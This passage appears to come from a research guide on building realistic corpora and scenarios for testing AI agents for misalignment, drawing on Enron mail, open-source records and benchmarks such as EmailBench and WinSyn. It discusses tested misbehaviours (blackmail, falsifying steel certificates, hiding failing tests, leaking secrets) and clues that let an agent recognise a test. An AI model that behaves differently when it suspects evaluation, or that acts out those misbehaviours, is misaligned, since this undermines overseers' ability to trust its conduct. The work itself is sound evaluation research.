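Developers of open-source software publish their code and usually their working records too. A repository stores every saved change to the code as a commit, with its author, the time and a short explanation. An issue tracker holds bug reports and requests. Other developers comment on a change before it goes in, often line by line. The project publishes release notes with each new version.

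These records are linked to one another, whereas the Enron mail mostly lacks even the link between a message and its reply. A commit can cite the issue it fixes, and a review comment is attached to the line it criticises. A researcher can therefore follow a piece of work from the first complaint to the published fix and measure how long each step took.

Some projects also discuss their work on public mailing lists, which can be compared directly with the Enron emails. Miao and colleagues used the mailing list archive of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Their collection has about 165,000 messages from 1,104 participants in 135 working groups, sent between January 2015 and January 2025. They compared it with a subset of the Enron emails that has 34,000 messages from 149 employees, sent between January 2000 and April 2002.

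The median Task Force participant sent 42 emails in the ten years, or about 4 a year, while the median Enron employee sent 87 in a little over two years, or about 37 a year. The true gap is probably smaller, because many Task Force participants must have been active for only part of the decade. It is still large, as one would expect if most people write to a list only occasionally, while office mail is part of a daily job.

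The timing differs as well. Miao and colleagues calculate burstiness from the gaps between messages:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Someone who writes at perfectly regular intervals scores −1, and someone whose messages come in clusters separated by long silences scores close to 1. Enron's score is 0.67, which means the standard deviation is about five times the average gap. The Task Force's score is 0.83, which means it is about eleven times the average. A designer who used the Task Force as the baseline for an office would create staff who fall silent for far longer than Enron's did.

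Mailing lists also need different preparation from mailboxes, because contributors write to a list's address rather than to named colleagues and may send one message to several lists. Miao and colleagues had to match list aliases to individual people, and they kept cross-posted messages. Researchers studying who writes to whom should therefore check how recipients were identified before comparing a mailing list with company email. Much larger crawls of public mailing lists exist, though some are open only to academic researchers.

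### Real projects inside invented companies

Designers of agent benchmarks already use open-source projects to fill generated environments. The best-documented example is *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a software start-up to test whether agents can complete ordinary office tasks. The company's name, history and staff are invented, but its supposed products are real open-source projects. They include the graph database JanusGraph, the streaming database RisingWave, an AI platform that combines OpenHands and llama.cpp, a web crawler, a search engine and a tool for building applications.

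Xu and colleagues ran the company's internal websites on their own machines so that they could restore the sites to the same state before each test. GitLab hosts the code repositories, Plane tracks tasks, ownCloud stores files and RocketChat handles messages. The researchers assigned invented employees to the real projects. For example, Li Ming manages the JanusGraph team and Zhang Wei works on RisingWave. A language model plays these colleagues and answers when the agent writes to them.

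One task combines real and invented parts. The agent must find the unfinished issues in RisingWave's current work cycle, move them to the next cycle and notify the people responsible. It must then copy the RisingWave code, run a script that checks how much of the code the tests cover, upload a report, and revise it after comments from a simulated project manager. The code is real, with the size and complications of real software, but the deadline, the manager and the people responsible are invented.

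With this approach, the real project's history normally names its contributors, none of whom appear on the invented company's staff list. Unless the designers rewrite that history, an agent that reads it could notice that the supposed employees never wrote any of the code. This mismatch does little harm in TheAgentCompany, which measures competence, but in a misalignment test the agent could infer from it that the company is not real.

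The open-source projects supplied only part of the company's data. Xu and colleagues say they wrote the rest from their own experience of the relevant jobs. Of their 175 tasks, 69 concern software engineering, 29 human resources, 15 administration and 12 finance. In one finance task, the agent must fill in a US tax form from the company's accounts and wage records, and no open-source project publishes such records. Xu and colleagues worked with two senior professionals on the human resources, administration and finance tasks, but acknowledge that much of the content came from introspection and may not match what people do in companies.

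The models Xu and colleagues tested, which are now old, did better on the software tasks than on many administrative and financial tasks that people would find easier. The researchers suggest this is because developers have concentrated on coding, and because administrative and financial data are usually private and so rarely available for training. That privacy would also explain why such data are scarce for test environments.

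*TheMCPCompany* (2025) tests agents with large sets of tools. It reuses the whole environment that Xu and colleagues built around an invented start-up, on the grounds that this environment is closer to real-world applications than other benchmarks. Their choices about the start-up therefore carry over into later tests. Good results on several benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem if the benchmarks all share one company.

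Chat is the hardest record of a software team's work to obtain, because companies don't publish their channels. For *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) staged the conversations by starting real research projects, each with its own Slack channel. People led the projects, and coding agents with their own Slack and GitHub accounts worked as research assistants who reported to them. The dataset contains about 3,000 messages in 15 channels, with links to 14 real GitHub repositories and 9 Google Docs.

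People wrote 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The agents wrote the other 30% or so, with light changes at most. The researchers also edited messages that sounded too much like AI, replaced real passwords for online services with fake ones, and checked statements against the repositories to correct false ones. The messages therefore describe work that took place, and readers can check many of them against the code.

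*SlackBench* is a weaker measure of how real teams chat. Li, Mao and colleagues steered the agents with instructions and with hints in their prompts, so the length and tone of the conversations partly reflect what they thought a research group sounds like. A generated company matched to these channels would resemble another simulation. Some open-source communities publish logs of real conversations, including Ubuntu's help channels, but these mostly show strangers solving technical problems.

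### What open-source work leaves out

Contributors to a public project know that anyone can read what they write, now or in ten years. The author of an eavescast memo knows this too, but for contributors publicity is normal rather than a threat. They may be blunt about bad code, but they have little reason to mention a client's complaint, a colleague's illness or a planned redundancy.

Many contributors are also volunteers. They can ignore a request or leave without notice, and the maintainers who decide which changes to accept have no power over their pay. A question left unanswered for three weeks may stay open, whereas in a company a manager may follow up with the developer. Response times from a volunteer project would therefore make a poor baseline for an office.

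Open-source and company work overlap. A company develops RisingWave, and Microsoft develops the code editor VS Code, so paid staff with managers write much of the code in both. Their public records show the technical side of company work, but not the planning meetings, staff reviews and budget arguments behind it.

How much this matters depends on the misbehaviour researchers are testing for. Open-source repositories supply nearly everything needed to test whether an agent would hide a failing test or slip a weakness into the code, including reviewers who might catch the change. They are much less useful for testing whether an agent would leak secrets, because their contents are already public. The blackmail scenario also depended on private mail and a manager with the power to replace the agent. Avocado, the Enron corpus and the opioid archive are better models for those situations.

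Customer support is missing from both open-source records and published company records. Open-source issue trackers contain complaints, but mainly from technically skilled users, and the person who answers often can't offer a refund or look up an account. Companies' help-desk records are full of customers' personal details, which is a good reason not to publish them.

Some designers generate records instead of using real ones. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a product that creates a company with ordinary program code, not a language model, so the same settings always produce the same company. The product simulates Zendesk (help desk), Salesforce (sales) and Jira (issue tracking), among others. An agent sends the simulated Zendesk the same requests it would send the real one and gets results in the same form. The realism is in how the software behaves,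 and the records don't come from any actual customer.

Generated tickets have an advantage over a real archive. The benchmark's designers can plant a false status, for instance by marking a solved ticket as open, and their grading program has both the planted status and the true one. In a real company's records, a ticket marked open may be open or someone may have forgotten to close it, and after a few years nobody can find out which. A tester has to know the truth to prove that an agent gave a false report, so even an environment built on real records may need some invented ones at the point being tested.

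### Which records exist for which tool

There are many real collections of email, documents and code, but few of chat, support tickets or calendars. The table groups the collections described so far by the kind of record an agent would encounter.

| Kind of record | Real collections | What is missing or unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Enron; Avocado; the opioid archive; Sony Pictures; the Task Force's mailing lists | Enron's mail is over twenty years old; the Task Force's lists are public discussion, not office mail |
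| Chat | Conti's logs; public help channels such as Ubuntu's | Ordinary company chat; *SlackBench* stages it around real code |
| Tickets | Issue trackers of open-source projects | Support requests to companies; the benchmark on Era by Eon generates them by program |
| Documents | Attachments in the EDRM version of Enron and in Avocado; tobacco, opioid and Juul records; invoices in DocILE | Many older documents are scans, and lawsuits decided which subjects the archives cover |
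| Calendars | Avocado | Only one company, and access requires a licence |
| Code | Open-source repositories, with commits and review comments | Private code and the private discussion behind public code |

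## How is a real corpus turned into a test scenario?

Designers who start from real records must decide how much of them to keep. They can give the agent the original messages, or keep the themes and people and write new text. They can also expand one real document into months of invented activity, or borrow only company names and a historical period. The more they invent, the better they know what is true inside the environment, but more of the text the agent reads comes from a language model instead of people at work.

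Only one of the projects described here, a simulated steel plant, tests for misbehaviour. The others train or test models on office skills, or measure what a model memorises, but a designer of misalignment tests could borrow any of their methods.

### Real mailboxes with generated questions

ART-E is an assistant that answers questions about its user's email, such as when a colleague plans to move to Portland. The company OpenPipe trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score for each attempt. For the training to carry over to real use, the mailboxes had to be large and varied, with believable messages. A company can't simply ask a thousand people for their personal email (Corbitt, 2025, *How to Train Your Agent*), so OpenPipe used the Enron corpus, which gave the agent inboxes with tens of thousands of real messages.

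Real mail doesn't come with questions and correct answers, so OpenPipe started from the emails. It gave a language model 20 emails at a time and asked for questions a user might ask that those emails could answer. OpenPipe stored each question with its answer and source emails, then removed the questions that real users seemed unlikely to ask, which left a few thousand. According to Corbitt, the model that wrote the questions was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but according to OpenPipe's written account, it was GPT-4.1. During training, another model judged each of the agent's answers against the stored one, and the team had to adjust this judge until it was consistent about which differences in wording mattered.

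OpenPipe started from Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model that at first did much worse than the leading models. After training, it answered 96% of the test questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, the best of the models OpenPipe prompted without training. The run cost about $80 in computing and took a week of an experienced engineer's time. Others can try the approach with *ART* (2025), OpenPipe's open-source training software, though the software has changed since.

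Because the emails weren't written for an AI system, the agent had to search among jokes, newsletters and half-finished conversations, as it would in a real office. The stored answers are less reliable than the emails. The model that wrote each question had seen only 20 emails, so if an email outside that batch postponed the move to Portland, the judge would mark an agent wrong for giving the new date.

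Unaltered email works well for testing how an agent treats private information. Enron's mailboxes mention divorces and medical appointments, so a researcher could ask an agent about a gas contract and record whether it opens or repeats those messages. The mailboxes contain no threats to replace an AI agent or requests that it lie, so designers have to add such material to test how an agent responds to it.

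### A vendor's attempt to do without Enron

In March 2026, the data company Tonic claimed that ART-E could have been trained without real email. Its post, *Synthetic data is all you need for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also promotes Fabricate, the Tonic product that generated the replacement data.

Tonic asked Fabricate for a technology company with 100 staff in five departments, and it produced Vectrix Technologies. Each employee has a personality and a writing style. For example, one sends rambling emails at midnight and another writes sarcastically in lower case. Fabricate planned 914 events over twelve months, including a rift between the founders and pressure from the board over spending. From these it planned 995 email threads and wrote 1,964 emails, which are all the agent sees.

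The plans record which threads depend on which others, and Tonic used those links to write questions that can't be answered from a single email. One question is how an employee's audit of software subscriptions influenced later budget decisions. OpenPipe could hardly have done this with batches of 20 Enron emails, because nobody at Enron recorded which conversations led to which.

Even with the plans, 14% of the reference answers in Tonic's first drafts contained a claim that the emails did not support. The rate was 2% for the simplest questions and 30% for a harder level. Tonic therefore had a second model compare every claim with the emails.

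Tonic then trained another open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the Vectrix questions and tested it on Enron questions. Its score there rose from 80.5% to 86.0%, compared with 85% for both o3 and GPT-4.1 mini. This is some evidence that training on invented email can improve an agent's ability to search real email. Tonic doesn't report training the same model on Enron, so the result doesn't show whether invented email is as good for training as Enron's. The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, since Tonic found that one sentence in the agent's instructions could move scores by up to 14 points. The model's developers may also have included Enron's messages in the general text they trained it on earlier.

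An agent's conduct may not transfer even if its search skills transfer perfectly. It could look up a date equally well in both mailboxes and still treat the people in one of them as fictional.

### Real themes and people, new messages

Singh and colleagues built EmailBench, their invented mailbox for Vince Kaminski, in four stages. They first searched the raw Enron mail for themes, working relationships, and common types of message, such as executive summaries and meeting follow-ups. The themes included models that estimate how much a portfolio could lose, and Project Raptor, a group of entities that Enron used to keep losses out of its accounts.

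A program then generated the 65 messages, 50 in the inbox and 15 in the sent folder. For each message, it takes a sender, a subject template, an importance level and a thread, and sets the date a fixed number of hours or days before 10:00 GMT on October 15, 2001. The program always produces the same mailbox, so every model gets the same test.

The Enron messages included no calendar or task list, so in the third stage Singh and colleagues invented 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items, along with planning boards and a mail filter. They based these on the themes of the messages. Finally, they linked the records so that people who send emails also attend meetings, and to-do items refer to projects mentioned in the emails. They made two meetings, about FERC and Dynegy, overlap so that a task can require the agent to find the conflict. Automated accounts such as EnronOnline send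 messages that the agent must learn to treat as noise.

These links let the designers set tasks that involve several tools, such as finding the participants in an email thread, looking for a free hour and booking a meeting. They also make many results easy to check by program. Eight model configurations attempted all 206 tasks, and the best passed 33.5%. The environment may have caused some failures, since 30 tasks name a different user but every run used Kaminski's mailbox.

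A mailbox of 65 messages is tiny compared with Kaminski's real sent folder, which alone holds 3,462 files. An agent can read all 65 messages, so it hardly needs to search. A designer of misalignment tests would also struggle to make an incriminating email blend in among so few messages.

EmailBench marks every third message as unread, and this rule determines the answer to at least one task. In that task, the model must find what percentage of each sender's emails is unread and which senders are above 50%. The answer depends on the order in which the program created the messages, whereas in a real mailbox it would reflect whom the owner tends to ignore.

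The mailbox also doesn't fully respond to the agent's actions. The environment logs that an agent has moved a message, but it still returns the original mailbox when the agent lists its messages. In one run, an agent had to sort an inbox into three new folders. It moved the mail, listed it again, created the same three folders a second time and was still working when it reached its limit of 15 steps. Singh and colleagues caution that this run doesn't separate the effect of the frozen mailbox from that of poor planning. The fault would matter more in a misalignment test, because an agent that deleted evidence and then found it still there would have good reason to conclude that the mailbox was not real.

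Singh and colleagues kept real names, job titles and some email addresses of Enron staff. They warn readers not to treat the generated messages as statements by these people, a mistake that is more dangerous when a scenario invents wrongdoing. Real names can also make the mailbox contradict public history. Jeffrey Skilling appears in it as an email sender and meeting participant, but the real Skilling resigned as chief executive on August 14, 2001, two months before the mailbox's fixed date. Unless his messages and meetings date from before his resignation, a model that knows the Enron story could notice the error.

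### One public document expanded into months of work

WinSyn keeps the facts of one document and invents everything around them. Sutradhar and colleagues used two real seed documents, a Stripe blog post about analysing billing data in real time and the October 2025 VS Code release notes. Neither describes a team's daily work, so the pipeline has to invent it.

It first creates a company and 20 to 25 employees, with roles, backgrounds and managers. It then divides the project into five to ten "epics", software teams' term for large pieces of work that last weeks or months. Next, it checks that every fact in the seed document belongs to at least one epic and that no epic makes a claim the document doesn't support. Each epic becomes five to ten tasks, each with dates, staff and a list of the files it must produce. A program can then confirm that an earlier task has produced every file a task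 needs.

Next, the pipeline writes a diary entry for every task on every working day. The entry states what each person did, what held them up, who solved the problem and who worked together. Finally, the pipeline writes the emails, with one thread for each task. It skips days when the diary records no progress notes, problems or cooperation, since an email about them would be empty.

Sutradhar and colleagues considered letting simulated employees pursue their goals freely, but judged that such a simulation would be hard to keep coherent. These simulations can go wrong, as when Miao and colleagues' email agents gradually stopped starting conversations. Planning also gives the designers known correct answers. The pipeline writes the test questions and answers from the diaries before any email exists, and then keeps them fixed. When it writes the emails, it may add details but not change an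 answer.

After that, the pipeline adds distracting messages. Some are routine, such as out-of-office replies and maintenance notices. Others come from an invented team with a similarly named project, or contain a mistake that a colleague later corrects. A model checks that the misleading messages don't change any answer.

The Stripe project consists of 127 emails among 22 employees over 117 days, and the VS Code project of 142 emails among 23 employees over 100 days. The Stripe team sends just over one email a day, and each member sends about six on average over the whole project. The median Enron employee in Miao and colleagues' data sent roughly twice as many in the same time. Sutradhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how closely their data match real business data, which would require distance measures for comparing collections of text. They also left out customers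 and company jargon.

The seed document gives the project real technical content, which a language model might otherwise keep vague. But release notes list what a team shipped and rarely include the features it dropped. Because the pipeline rejects epics that go beyond the document, its invented team will tend to work towards an outcome that a real team could not have been sure of, though the pipeline does invent problems and delays along the way.

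### Real names and period details only

One misalignment test puts a model called Meltus in charge of email and quality records at a steel plant. Production is behind schedule, and staff ask Meltus to alter the certificates that state the steel's chemical composition, so that substandard batches can go to customers. The test's builder invented the staff but used the real names of a steelmaker and several customers to make the setting more realistic, picking them arbitrarily. One email also contains real headlines from a steel trade association. Most of the other detail, such as the plant's hourly output, comes from the builder's familiarity with the industry.

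Most of the models refused to falsify the records, even when their instructions put deliveries first. The test had no version with invented company names, so it is impossible to tell whether the real names made a difference. The builder also found that language models wrote weak industrial scenarios without a lot of human editing and were poor at working out how a plant might use an AI agent. Real plant records could have helped with both problems in a way that familiar company names do not.

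A prompt can also supply period detail without any records. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model memorises from its training text. They mixed invented emails into the real Enron training mail so they could check whether the model had memorised them. Their prompt specified an email of about 100 words from a large American energy and commodities company between 1998 and 2002. It excluded smartphones, Slack and Zoom, gave Outlook and Lotus Notes as the email software, suggested topics such as the trading floor and office politics, and required realistic names instead of placeholders.

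As Mitchell and colleagues point out, writing such a prompt takes no private data, only knowledge of the basic format. A bank could therefore describe its correspondence to an outside tester without sharing any messages. The drawback is that the researchers generated 6,000 emails for each set from the same prompt, and nothing kept people and events consistent from one email to another. This didn't matter in their study, which needed separate and unusual messages, but an agent reading them as one mailbox would find thousands of people with no shared history.

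### Adding the event under test

Real records seldom contain the exact situation a misalignment test needs, so the designer has to add it and make the surrounding records consistent with it. Suppose the agent works in the mailbox of a risk manager at an energy company. A trader has hidden a loss, and the trader's boss asks the agent to leave the loss out of the weekly summary. The researchers want to know whether the agent complies.

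Before writing any emails for an event, a designer should record what happened and when, who knows, how each person found out, and which messages or files prove it. Tonic's plan for Vectrix similarly lists the key people in each event, its level of confidentiality, and the events that led to it or followed from it. The designer can then fix the recorded facts, as Sutradhar and colleagues fixed their answers, and let a model add only details that don't change them.

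Once the emails exist, the designer adds matching calendar entries and files, then checks the mailbox for contradictions. The designer also makes a control copy of the mailbox that includes the loss but not the boss's request. If the agent's summary of that copy also omits the loss, the agent may just write poor summaries.

The amount of real material determines where the event can go and what it is likely to disturb.

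| What the designer kept | Where to add the event | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages | A new thread near the end of the mailbox | Later real messages show no sign of the event |
| Real themes and people | The program or prompt that writes the messages | Public facts about the real people contradict it |
| One real document | The document itself, before expansion | The pipeline removes the event if the document doesn't mention it |
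| Names and period only | Any of the emails | The few emails contradict one another |

With a pipeline like WinSyn, the designer would write the hidden loss into the seed document. The loss would then pass into the epics, tasks, diaries and emails, where people could react to it. The designer could also add the loss at the end, as WinSyn does with its corrected mistakes. For example, a colleague could report a wrong profit figure and then correct it, and the boss could ask the agent to use the wrong figure.

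#### Dates

A designer who uses Enron's 2001 messages may want to move them to a recent year, because the company had no AI agents then. Moving everything forward by 1,252 weeks turns Monday, October 15, 2001 into Monday, October 13, 2025 and keeps the weekends in place. But a message that mentions "Friday the 19th" would then be wrong, because that Friday becomes the 17th. Thanksgiving, which fell on November 22 in 2001, moves to November 20, a week before the 2025 holiday. The designer would have to find and change such references, along with any mention of prices, elections or software from the time.

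A wrong time stamp can also reveal that an event is made up. In the steel-plant test, a production manager writes to Meltus twice. In her second email, she says that she has spoken to the quality manager. The email has the same time stamp as her first, 9:52 a.m., but appears after the quality manager's 11:15 message in the inbox. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted the mismatch in its reasoning. It later described the situation as a test of whether it would put production before safety, and it refused. It did not mention the time stamp then, so the error may have had no effect.

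Sutradhar and colleagues had to correct a related error, in which a model's description of an epic referred to something that happened later. Adding an event can lead to the same mistake. If the model that writes the September emails has read the whole plan, a colleague in those emails may mention the loss before anyone has discovered it.

#### Threads and copies

If a designer inserts an email into the middle of a real thread, the text quoted in later replies won't include it. The designer can avoid this problem by starting a new thread or replying to the last message of an old one.

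The email should also appear in the sender's sent folder and every recipient's inbox, as a real one would, because an agent that can search the whole company's mail might notice missing copies. If the email mentions a spreadsheet of trades, the designer has to create that spreadsheet with figures that match the email.

An inserted email's style is harder to match when the mailbox already holds many real messages from its supposed sender. A designer could run the email through an authorship checker like Dube's and rewrite it if the checker attributes it to someone else.

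#### Who knew what

Suppose an auditor sends proof of the loss to five colleagues. If the colleagues' later messages are real Enron emails, they will show no sign that anyone knows about the loss. The designer could rewrite those messages, but then they would no longer be real. The designer could more easily tell fewer people, or put the event in the last hours of the mailbox, before anyone has had time to react. But a late event puts the important messages together at the top of the inbox, which risks the "Chekhov's gun" effect that Anthropic suspected in its blackmail scenario.

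The proof must also reach the agent by a believable route. If the agent reads only the risk manager's mailbox, the auditor must have written to the risk manager, who may then already know about the loss, and there would be little point in hiding it. The scenario works better if the risk manager has not yet opened the auditor's email, so the designer must choose which messages are unread. A fixed rule like EmailBench's would mark messages as read or unread without regard to what the risk manager should know.

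Tonic had a program confirm that every email behind an answer was accessible from the relevant inbox, and 6% of its draft tasks failed. A designer could extend this check to each person in the scenario. For every email, the program would list the messages its writer could have seen by then, and a model or a human reader would look for facts in the email that came from anywhere else. The check would miss anything colleagues told one another in person, so the designer should also write those conversations into the record of the event.

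#### What the agent already knows

A model may know things about a real company that aren't in the company's mailbox. On October 16, 2001, the day after EmailBench's fixed moment, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. If someone at Enron asked an agent on October 15 to hide a trading loss, the agent might respond to its knowledge of the scandal as much as to the request.

Renaming the company and its staff would weaken the connection to Enron, but the designer has to replace the names everywhere, including nicknames, initials, email addresses and text quoted in replies. Even then, some details will still make Enron easy to identify, such as its energy trading business in Houston, its power plant at Dabhol and its near-merger with Dynegy.

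## How do you measure whether generated records resemble real ones?

A designer who has built a mailbox from Enron's themes, or expanded a blog post into months of project email, still has to check how closely the result resembles real mail. Each message can look genuine in a mailbox that is unlike real mail as a whole, so reading a few is not enough. The designer needs to measure the difference between the generated and real collections numerically, and compare it with the difference between two samples of real mail. Sutradhar and colleagues did neither for WinSyn.

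### What to count

Nine quantities are worth measuring, and most have a published value for at least one real collection. The Yahoo Mail figures in the table below come from *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, which covers 187 million emails between pairs of people who had each replied to the other at least five times. The Enron figure for messages per person comes from *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), and the Enron figure for two-way links comes from Miao and colleagues.

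| Quantity | A real value | What can change the value |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | Yahoo Mail replies: median 43 words, mean 153 | Quoted text and signatures |
| Reply time | Yahoo Mail: median 47 minutes, mean 1,157 | Whether the clock starts at the first or the last unanswered message |
| Thread depth | Yahoo Mail: median 2 messages, mean 3.76 | The rule for grouping messages into threads |
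| Messages per person | Enron: 0.93 a day on average | Whether mail to outsiders counts |
| Who writes to whom | Enron: 30% of links run in both directions | Whether an email to five people makes one link or five |
| Time of day | Enron: busy in working hours, quiet in the evening and at weekends | The time zone |
| Vocabulary | No single figure; rates of particular words and constructions | Names, dates and topics |
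| Duplicates | EDRM version of Enron: about 455,000 distinct messages out of 1.3 million | Which folders the researcher includes |
| Share of messages bearing on the tested event | Usually very small | Whose mailbox, and in which weeks |

In the first two rows, the mean Yahoo reply is more than three times as long as the median one, and the mean reply time is about 25 times the median, because a few replies are very long or very late. The most common length is five words, yet 30% of replies exceed 100 words. If a designer told a language model to write replies of about 153 words, the replies would match the mean, but almost none would have a typical length. It is safer to compare whole distributions, for example the share of messages in each of several length bands.

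Yahoo Mail is a public email service, and the study included only users who agreed to take part. The study also treated every email as a message between two people, whereas office mail often goes to a group. Its figures are a reasonable first guide, but a designer with access to Enron or Avocado should calculate the same quantities from those emails.

The number of messages per person depends heavily on how it is defined. Di Cursi and colleagues' average of 0.93 a day comes to about 340 emails a year, while the median employee in Miao and colleagues' Enron data sent about 37. Part of the gap arises because a few people wrote far more than the rest, which raises the mean above the median. Designers can reweight the mail to allow for that. The two groups also counted different mail. Miao and colleagues' network has only 149 people, while Di Cursi and colleagues counted mail from 158 mailbox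 owners to 11,811 contacts. A generated company whose 22 employees write only to one another needs a baseline made from internal mail.

Di Cursi and colleagues also grouped each person's contacts by how often that person wrote to them. In the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's model of offline relationships, people keep in touch weekly with about 5 others, monthly with about 15, and every six months with about 50. Enron's staff partly followed this pattern, with stable inner circles and an outer one of about 50. Generated companies can rarely reproduce the outer circle, because Di Cursi and colleagues counted only relationships that lasted at least six months, and WinSyn's projects, for example, last four months. A designer can still check that each employee writes often to a few colleagues and seldom to the others.

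Researchers usually compare vocabulary by how often certain words or constructions appear. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, uses 50,046 EnronSent messages as its only human reference for email. It uses them to set normal values for variation in paragraph length and for the frequency of particular constructions. *SlopBench* describes the result as distance from a human domain reference, which it notes is a narrower claim than distance from human writing. It also notes that a norm for a whole domain cannot show what a person would have written in response to a particular request.

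A designer may want a separate vocabulary profile for each employee, so that the staff don't all sound alike. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* builds profiles for any Enron sender with at least five emails. Five short emails are enough to calculate an average sentence length, but not to learn much about which words a person prefers.

### How much of the mail concerns the event?

Every misalignment test has a central event, such as a hidden loss or a plan to replace the agent. The last quantity in the table is the share of messages that bear on that event. Ordinary studies of email have no equivalent, but the test's designer needs to know how large the share would be in a real mailbox.

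Lawyers face a similar question when they search a company's electronic records for material relevant to a case. *FOMO* (2021), a study of such searches, reports that relevant documents are typically a small subset of the collection. The rarest topic in its data occurred once in 704,180 documents, which is extreme, but even a prominent matter may make up very little of one person's mail.

Suppose one message in a thousand bears on the event. To include five relevant messages at that rate, a designer would need a mailbox of 5,000. In a mailbox of 65, the same five messages would make up 7.7% of the total, which is 77 times too high. An agent that reads the small mailbox cannot miss the event, so the test can show what the agent does with the information but not how often an agent doing routine work would come across it.

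To measure the share of relevant messages, a researcher can pick a comparable real event, draw messages at random from the mailboxes of the people involved, and have readers mark the relevant ones. The sample has to be large when relevant messages are rare. If the true share is one in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no relevant ones. Searching for names and project titles finds candidates faster, but it misses messages that refer to the event indirectly.

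The baseline also depends on which weeks it comes from. Di Cursi and colleagues cite earlier work that found Enron's email network became denser, more centralised and more connected during the company's crisis. A scenario about a company in trouble may therefore justify a higher share than an ordinary month would, as long as the designer takes the baseline from a similarly troubled period.

### Turning a difference into a number

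After measuring the same quantity in the real and generated records, a researcher can use a distance measure to express the difference as a single number. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Message length | Real mail | Generated mail | Difference | Contribution to Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.105 |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.024 |
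| Long | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.018 |

The simplest measure is total variation distance, which adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of real messages in band i and qᵢ is the share of generated ones. In the example, TV is ½ × (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40, which means 40% of the generated messages would have to move to another band for the two sets of shares to match. The sum is halved because each misplaced message is counted twice, once in the band it should be in and once in the band it is in. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

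Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two, mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ):

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

In the example the mixture has shares of 0.30, 0.475 and 0.225. The short band contributes ½ × [0.50 log₂(0.50/0.30) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.30)], or 0.105 bits, and the three bands together give about 0.15 bits. Like total variation, the measure runs from 0 to 1. If someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two collections, draws a message from it and reveals only its length band, the band provides on average about 0.15 of the 1 bit of information needed to know which collection the message came from.

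The two measures are on different scales, so a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.15 does not mean a better match than a total variation of 0.40. If the designer halved every gap, total variation would also halve, to 0.20, while Jensen–Shannon divergence would fall by about four-fifths, to 0.03. A paper that reports only Jensen–Shannon divergence can therefore make a moderate mismatch look negligible.

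Neither measure accounts for the order of the bands. If the generated shares were 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55, total variation would still be 0.40, even though the missing short messages would now be long ones. Earth mover's distance accounts for order by multiplying the share that has to move by how far it has to move. It is 0.55 bands for the original example and 0.80 for this one. Miao and colleagues use it for the hours of the day, where being one hour late is a smaller error than being eight hours late.

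All these results depend on the choice of bands. With two wide bands, a comparison can miss a difference inside one of them, and with hundreds of narrow ones, chance differences add up. The designer should set the bands using the real mail before looking at the generated mail.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A designer who measures only length and reply time will miss any other difference between real and generated messages. The classifier two-sample test, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), trains a program to tell the two collections apart, so the designer doesn't have to choose what to measure in advance. The designer labels equal numbers of real and generated messages by origin, shuffles them and sets some aside. The program trains on the rest and then guesses the origin of the messages set aside.

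If the two collections come from the same distribution, the program can only guess, and its expected accuracy is 1/2. With n messages set aside, the standard error of that accuracy is

SE = 1 / (2√n)

With 400 messages the standard error is 0.025, so random guessing would give an accuracy above about 0.54 less than 5% of the time. In the invented example, a program given only the length band would do best by labeling every short message real and every other message generated. It would correctly label 50% of the real messages and 90% of the generated ones, for an accuracy of 0.70, which is eight standard errors above chance. With equal numbers from each collection, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½TV.

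Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to compare sets of papers from a machine-learning conference. When two sets covered the same subject, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials. When the subjects differed, it detected the difference every time, with between 138 and 394 papers set aside for testing. A designer can also see where two collections differ by reading the messages that the program classifies correctly with the most confidence, which isn't possible with a single distance.

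A program trained to tell real records from generated ones will use any clue, including ones unrelated to realism. It could separate raw Enron mail from generated mail almost perfectly by looking for the word "Enron", a date in 2001, the placeholder no_address@enron.com or a block of quoted history. High accuracy is therefore useful only after the designer has cleaned both collections in the same way and replaced names and dates. The designer should also keep each thread and each sender entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise the program may learn to recognise individual people, and the formula for the standard error, which assumes independent messages, will understate the uncertainty.

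An accuracy near 1/2 is harder to interpret, because the collections may be alike, or the program may be too weak or have too few messages to find the difference. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) argues that this kind of test is unsuitable for small datasets, because some of the data must go to training and the test can't use the full sample.

### The noise floor

Any two samples of real mail differ, so a distance above zero between generated and real mail proves little by itself. To find the noise floor, the researcher randomly splits the real corpus in half, measures the distance between the halves, and repeats this many times. The best result a generated mailbox can get on this test is to be no further from the real mail than the halves are from each other.

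The samples must be the same size as the generated mailbox, because small samples differ more by chance. Two random samples of 65 messages drawn from the real shares in the example would have an average total variation distance of about 0.09, compared with about 0.02 for samples of 1,000 and less than 0.01 for samples of 10,000. A distance of 0.07 could easily be due to chance in a mailbox of 65 messages, but it would be a clear mismatch in one of 10,000. The 0.40 in the example is far above the distance expected by chance at any of these sizes.

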